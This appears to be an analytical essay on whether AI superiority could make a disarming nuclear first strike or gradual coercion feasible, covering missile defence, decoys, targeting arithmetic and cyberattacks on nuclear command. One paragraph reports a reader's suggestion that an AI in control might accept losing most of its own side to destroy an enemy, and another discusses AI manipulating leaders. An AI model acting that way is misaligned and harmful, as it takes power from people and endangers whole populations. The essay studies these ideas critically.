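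Decoys can work during the boost phase too. A cheap rocket without a warhead could draw interceptors away from the real missiles. A rival could also attack the satellites. Of the 1,600 interceptors needed against one Hwasong-18, only two or three would be within reach of the launch site at a typical moment, and destroying them could open a gap for several minutes. Stein, Lewis and Lair, who wrote the FPRI study, think Russia and China could easily acquire highly effective countermeasures, and call the defence expensive but brittle. Pimpale replies that a country that had just suffered a first strike might lack the working weapons or coordination to attack satellites.

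Some nuclear weapons, such as hypersonic gliders, avoid these defences by manoeuvring through the upper atmosphere, which makes their paths hard to predict. But Pimpale points out that gliders are heavy, so Russia's largest missile can carry only three of them, compared with 16 ordinary warheads. Ordinary rockets also carry them into space, so interceptors in orbit could hit them while the rockets are still firing.

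Cruise missiles, short-range missiles launched from ships near the coast, and nuclear-armed underwater drones would each need another kind of defence. Pimpale is not very worried about underwater drones, because they can attack only coastal targets and sonar might detect them on the way. But a defence that stopped every ballistic missile would still fail if one such drone reached New York or Shanghai.

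The rival would probably have time to prepare these responses, because nobody could hide the launch of 100,000 interceptors. Better AI might let the defence quickly update its software for identifying decoys, but the defence would have to launch thousands more interceptors if the rival shortened its missiles' boost phase.

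## Whether a disarming first strike could be trusted to work

Even if an attacker's sensors could find nearly every enemy weapon and its interceptors could stop most of the surviving missiles, it would be using the whole system for the first time. Its leader would have to decide whether to risk losing several cities to a mistake.

President Kennedy faced a smaller version of this decision in October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The air force planned to send six aircraft against each of 32 to 36 launchers. According to the US State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, the air force's chief of staff put the chance of hitting the known targets at 90 percent. But Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* records that the known missiles were probably no more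 than 60 percent of the total. On those figures, the strike could be expected to destroy at most about 54 percent of the missiles.

The US State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* shows that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and General Maxwell Taylor told Kennedy they couldn't be absolutely sure an air strike would destroy every missile in Cuba. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, but he also had political reasons, so the case doesn't show that doubt alone stopped him. Better sensors might have found the missiles the Americans hadn't located. But the Americans also hadn't thought to count shorter-range nuclear weapons, and didn't know that Soviet troops on the island already had dozens of them.

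### Fearon's case

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a disarming first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers that might already be in the air, and buried stores of bombs, all at nearly the same time. Every sensor, missile and crew would have to perform as planned. Automation could replace the crews, but it would add hardware and software that can also fail. An air traffic system is complicated too, but its operators use it every day and learn from its faults. Nobody can practise a disarming strike on the real enemy, so Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success.

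Lalwani makes a similar point in the 80,000 Hours interview. She imagines advisers telling the president that an AI knows with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe that the AI had seen through every Chinese countermeasure, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. Stanley Sienkiewicz, writing at Harvard about strategic analysis, explained that analysts have to assume values for many unknowns before they can calculate anything, but a leader considering a real attack can't necessarily make the same assumptions.

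It is hard to test a missile enough to be very confident that it will work. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) reports that the United States typically gave a new long-range missile 25 to 30 flight tests, followed by five to ten a year. Even if all 30 tests succeed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 90 percent. It takes about 300 consecutive successful tests to show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon fails less than 1 percent of the time.

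A rich country with cheap missiles could run 300 tests and try its sensors on its own submarines. Fearon's argument is therefore weaker for individual components than for the whole attack, which would also have to work against any disguises the enemy had kept in reserve.

He also argues that a country that doubted its missiles could find other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. It might smuggle them into the attacker's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed or in distant orbits. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of American missile defence. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that missile submarines could patrol large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines couldn't follow. Some of these ideas are dangerous for the country that uses them. For example, if the other side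 found a bomb hidden in one of its cities, that could start the war the bomb was meant to prevent.

Fearon cites North Korea as proof that a weak state can deter a strong one. Winter-Levy adds that the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet neither country has been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conflict between states without nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un would probably accept a higher risk to stay in power than the United States would to remove him.

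But North Korea is imperfect proof, because its government survived for more than 50 years before its first nuclear test in 2006, helped by China and by artillery within range of Seoul. The United States has also never had anything like a century's lead over it in military technology.

### The arithmetic of 500 targets

Suppose a country keeps its nuclear weapons at 500 separate targets, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 0.7 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of destroying all 500. On average, five survive. If each survivor carries four warheads, the country can launch 20, and a defence that stops 90 percent of them still lets two through.

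To have a 99 percent chance of destroying every target, the attacker could fail against each one no more than about once in 50,000 attempts. Current forces fall far short of that. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes simulated Russian attacks on America's roughly 400 missile silos, which are the easiest targets because they don't move. The smallest attack left about 205 missiles, and an attack with all of Russia's ballistic missiles left about 102. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

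More accurate missiles would improve those results, and the attacker doesn't have to rely on the strike alone. Keeping the same 500 targets with four warheads each:

| Targets destroyed | Surviving warheads stopped | Warheads that arrive, on average | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20 | Practically zero |
| 99% | None | 20 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
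| 99.9% | None | 2 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.2 | 84% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.02 | 98% |

A defence that stops 90 percent of warheads would be almost useless against all 2,000, since 200 would arrive. After a strike that destroyed 99 percent of the targets, the same defence would raise the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 0.7 to 18 percent. Combining the two is the best technical argument for a disarming strike, because neither the strike nor the defence has to be nearly perfect by itself.

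Real targets carry different numbers of warheads, though. A mobile launcher might carry a few, but Winter-Levy says a submarine could carry as many as 200. If the one surviving target were a submarine with 100 warheads, a defence that stopped 90 percent of them would let ten through.

### When failures share a cause

These calculations assume that failures are independent. Bunn and Tsipis explain why some would happen together. If mapmakers place one missile silo 20 metres too far south, they may make the same mistake for the whole field, so every warhead aimed at that field lands 20 metres off. Random errors average out over an attack with 2,000 warheads because each warhead is a separate trial, but Bunn and Tsipis write that for an error all the warheads share, "the attack provides only a single trial".

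The shared mistake in an AI-planned attack might be a flaw in the tracking software that lets a new kind of decoy fool it everywhere. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of such a flaw. The attacker destroys 99.9 percent of the targets without the flaw and only 82 percent with it. The attacker still destroys 99 percent on average, but the outcomes are very different from those of independent failures. In each case below, the defence stops 90 percent of the surviving warheads.

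| How failures occur | Chance of destroying all 500 targets | Chance that no warhead arrives | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7% | 18% | More than 6 warheads arrive about once in 100 attacks |
| With a 5% chance of a shared flaw | 58% | 80% | About 36 arrive, once in 20 attacks |
| All together or not at all | 99% | 99% | About 200 arrive, once in 100 attacks |

On average, two warheads arrive in all three cases. Multiplying 0.99 by itself 500 times to show that a perfect strike is hopeless assumes that failures are independent, which may be false. Shared causes make complete success much more likely, but they also make failure much worse. The same flaw might also disable the defence, in which case the number of warheads arriving in the middle row's case would be about 360 instead of 36.

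The attacker also has to know how likely the shared flaw is. Testing 500 copies of the same software against the same simulated decoys doesn't provide 500 pieces of evidence about the enemy's real decoys. The test results might look the same whether the chance of a flaw was 5 percent or 30 percent. Bunn and Tsipis thought leaders would consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one. By that standard, a plan with an 80 percent chance of complete success and a small chance of losing dozens of cities looks very bad unless the alternative is almost as terrible.

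### Cyberattack on nuclear command

Instead of destroying every weapon, an attacker could try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, though also the hardest to assess. AI systems are already good at finding flaws in software, and a cyberattack needs no new factories or satellites that a rival could see.

The weapons themselves are poor targets for hackers. Goldstein and Salib point out that the first atomic bombs contained no computers, and that today's weapons are not connected to a network. The systems that detect attacks and carry orders are more exposed, because they have to communicate. Fearon expects governments to isolate them more strictly and to protect orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Isolation makes an attack much harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet program,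 for example, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges that had no internet connection.

Redundancy gives a country more than one way to send an order. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say the American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of cutting each of ten independent channels, it would have only a 35 percent chance of cutting all ten. But if all ten ran the same software, one flaw might let the attacker cut them all. Winter-Levy expects states to vary their software and radio frequencies, and to use some equipment that isn't digital.

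A cyberattack would also probably require lasting access to the system, which increases the risk of discovery, and the victim might take an intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack. Attackers can't test their program on the real network, so they have to model it from what they know about some of the world's most secret computers. And the effect would probably be temporary. For these reasons, Winter-Levy and the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* both present a cyberattack mainly as a way to gain time for attacks on the weapons themselves. A few hours might be very valuable if the attacker already knew where most of the weapons were.

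Cutting leaders off from their nuclear forces might also trigger the retaliation that the attacker wanted to prevent. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leaders. The Modern War Institute quotes a 2022 North Korean statement that a strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered the country's command system. These arrangements make a cyberattack less useful, but they also increase the risk that a technical fault or false alarm starts a nuclear war.

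### The best case for the attacker

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts much of this. It doubts that either a strike or a defence alone could give a leader enough confidence, but finds it plausible that the two together could succeed. Pimpale also considers missile defence essential, and he adds that the attacker would benefit from surprise. In peacetime, most nuclear weapons are in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose locations the attacker knows, so it has to search for only a handful of submarines. If there are five and it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, it has a 95 percent chance of destroying them all.

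A fast attack could remove much of the remaining difficulty. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while the target country's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response. The calculation for 500 targets is therefore too pessimistic for an attacker that achieves complete surprise. But complete surprise means attacking in peacetime, when the attacker's leader has the least reason to accept any risk of losing a city. In a crisis, that leader might be more willing to attack, but the rival would send more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons.

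A country with a large lead in AI might also be able to strike before its rivals could develop countermeasures. Pimpale thinks a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare the attack. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether the leader can turn progress in AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. He worries most about a breakthrough in analysing data that the leader already collects. Rivals might never notice such an improvement in software, though they would see a fleet of new satellites.

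The Modern War Institute supports this worry by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, but nothing comparable would reveal a new AI system. The attacker faces the same uncertainty, because its rival might have used AI to improve its decoys without the attacker noticing. The institute expects leads in this contest to be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

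Winter-Levy thinks institutions would slow even a very fast take-off. A military that received a new tracking system overnight would still have to test it, rewrite its plans and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the enemy. These delays are a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few weeks would be decisive. They matter less if the lead is several years, because the rival's institutions can be slow too. The Soviet navy, for example, took a long time to respond when American submarines were following its own.

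### How many cities a leader would risk

How much certainty an attacker needs depends on how much damage it will accept. Winter-Levy writes that nuclear strategists disagree about this. Some think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons achieves little, since the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. Others favor damage limitation, arguing that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so it is worth being able to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible. American policy has long favored damage limitation.

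The two schools are partly answering different questions. In the example with 500 targets, destroying 90 percent of them and stopping 90 percent of the remaining warheads reduces the number that arrive from 2,000 to 20. A leader who was certain the enemy was about to launch all 2,000 might think the attack worthwhile. But if the alternative was peace, the 20 nuclear explosions that followed would be the worst disaster in the country's history. A strike that would only partly succeed is therefore much more dangerous as a temptation in a crisis, when each side fears the other will strike first, than as a plan for world domination.

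Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments and countries already at war might accept the loss of a city or two. He also expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads, which could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken the moral objection to a first strike, but it would not protect the attacker's own cities.

In a comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader argues that an AI might accept losses that no government would. If it could spread its computers widely and restore damaged copies from backups, it might accept losing 99 percent of its own side as long as the enemy lost everything. This matters if the AI itself is in control, as adherents of the extinction doctrine fear. But the AI would still need power stations and chip factories, which take years to rebuild, and the argument holds only if no third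 country would be left to attack what remained.

The essay replies that human leaders might change too, because a government has less practical need to protect its civilians once machines do most of the work. Its author worries less about deliberate nuclear war than about leaders taking greater risks in disputes over territory or resources.

### Gradual coercion

A country with a large lead might never need to attack its rival's nuclear weapons. It could demand one concession at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States builds overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan while using propaganda to persuade China's elite that they would lose a war there. The United States could also sabotage Chinese industry in ways it could deny, which would widen its lead and make the next demand easier.

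Nuclear deterrence offers little protection against the early steps. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. They expect a country that lost the AI race to lose much of its influence abroad but still be able to defend its own territory.

The essay recognises that nobody can tell in advance which demand will go too far. One leader might put up with great losses, while another might respond violently to a small humiliation. An AI that could predict or manipulate leaders would reduce this risk. The author expects such persuasion to work well on unaided leaders, but much less well on those whose own AI systems check the arguments. Winter-Levy is more doubtful about coercion in general. He describes the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda against nuclear-armed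 states as extremely mixed at best.

Pimpale suggests a less gradual version, in which the leader openly builds the forces for a disarming strike and the rival gives in without a fight. That would avoid the risks of a surprise attack, but the rival would see what it had to counter. It might also doubt that the leader would use an untested system.

Gradual coercion is a more serious challenge to Fearon's position than the disarming strike, because it doesn't depend on thousands of steps going right on one day. But it takes time, and a state that has already made several concessions has a strong reason to resist the next one.

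### China, Russia and the smaller powers

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches different conclusions about different countries. It argues that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent. China has only about 600 warheads, but its own AI industry could help it hide its weapons, build more of them and advise its leaders. Each step would make an American attack less certain to succeed and give China time to make the next improvement.

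Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that the United States and China will outgrow it until nuclear weapons are its only source of influence, and suggests that it might then collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. The Soviet case only partly supports this, because Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and nationalism in the republics helped bring down the state along with economic pressure. North Korea has also been poor for decades without collapsing.

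According to the essay, the remaining nuclear powers would be much easier to overcome, and arithmetic supports this. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each target has a 61 percent chance of destroying them all if there are 50, and a 90 percent chance if there are ten. Many of these countries also depend on larger ones, as North Korea depends on China for coal and food. But some have powerful allies, so an attacker might have to disarm Britain, France and the United States together, which would bring the number of targets back into the hundreds.

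### Wars caused by the belief

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Even if no AI could make a disarming strike work, a government that expected its rival to succeed might attack the rival's data centres, chip factories or researchers first. Mueller compares this to Japan in 1941, whose leaders went to war with the United States out of strategic desperation and were defeated.

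Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but worries about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack. Measures that protect a deterrent can make such a crisis more dangerous. Pimpale expects worried governments to build more weapons, leave less time for decisions and rely more on launching before incoming warheads land. Winter-Levy adds that giving officers the authority to launch on their own, or driving launchers faster to avoid detection, makes accidents more likely.

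The Modern War Institute notes that uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed can deter a leader from attempting one, but leaders who doubt that their own weapons would survive may feel pressure to use them early. Mueller therefore advises whichever country leads in AI not to exaggerate what the technology could do in war, though he concedes that companies looking for investors have every incentive to do so. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a frightened rival would gain less by striking first.
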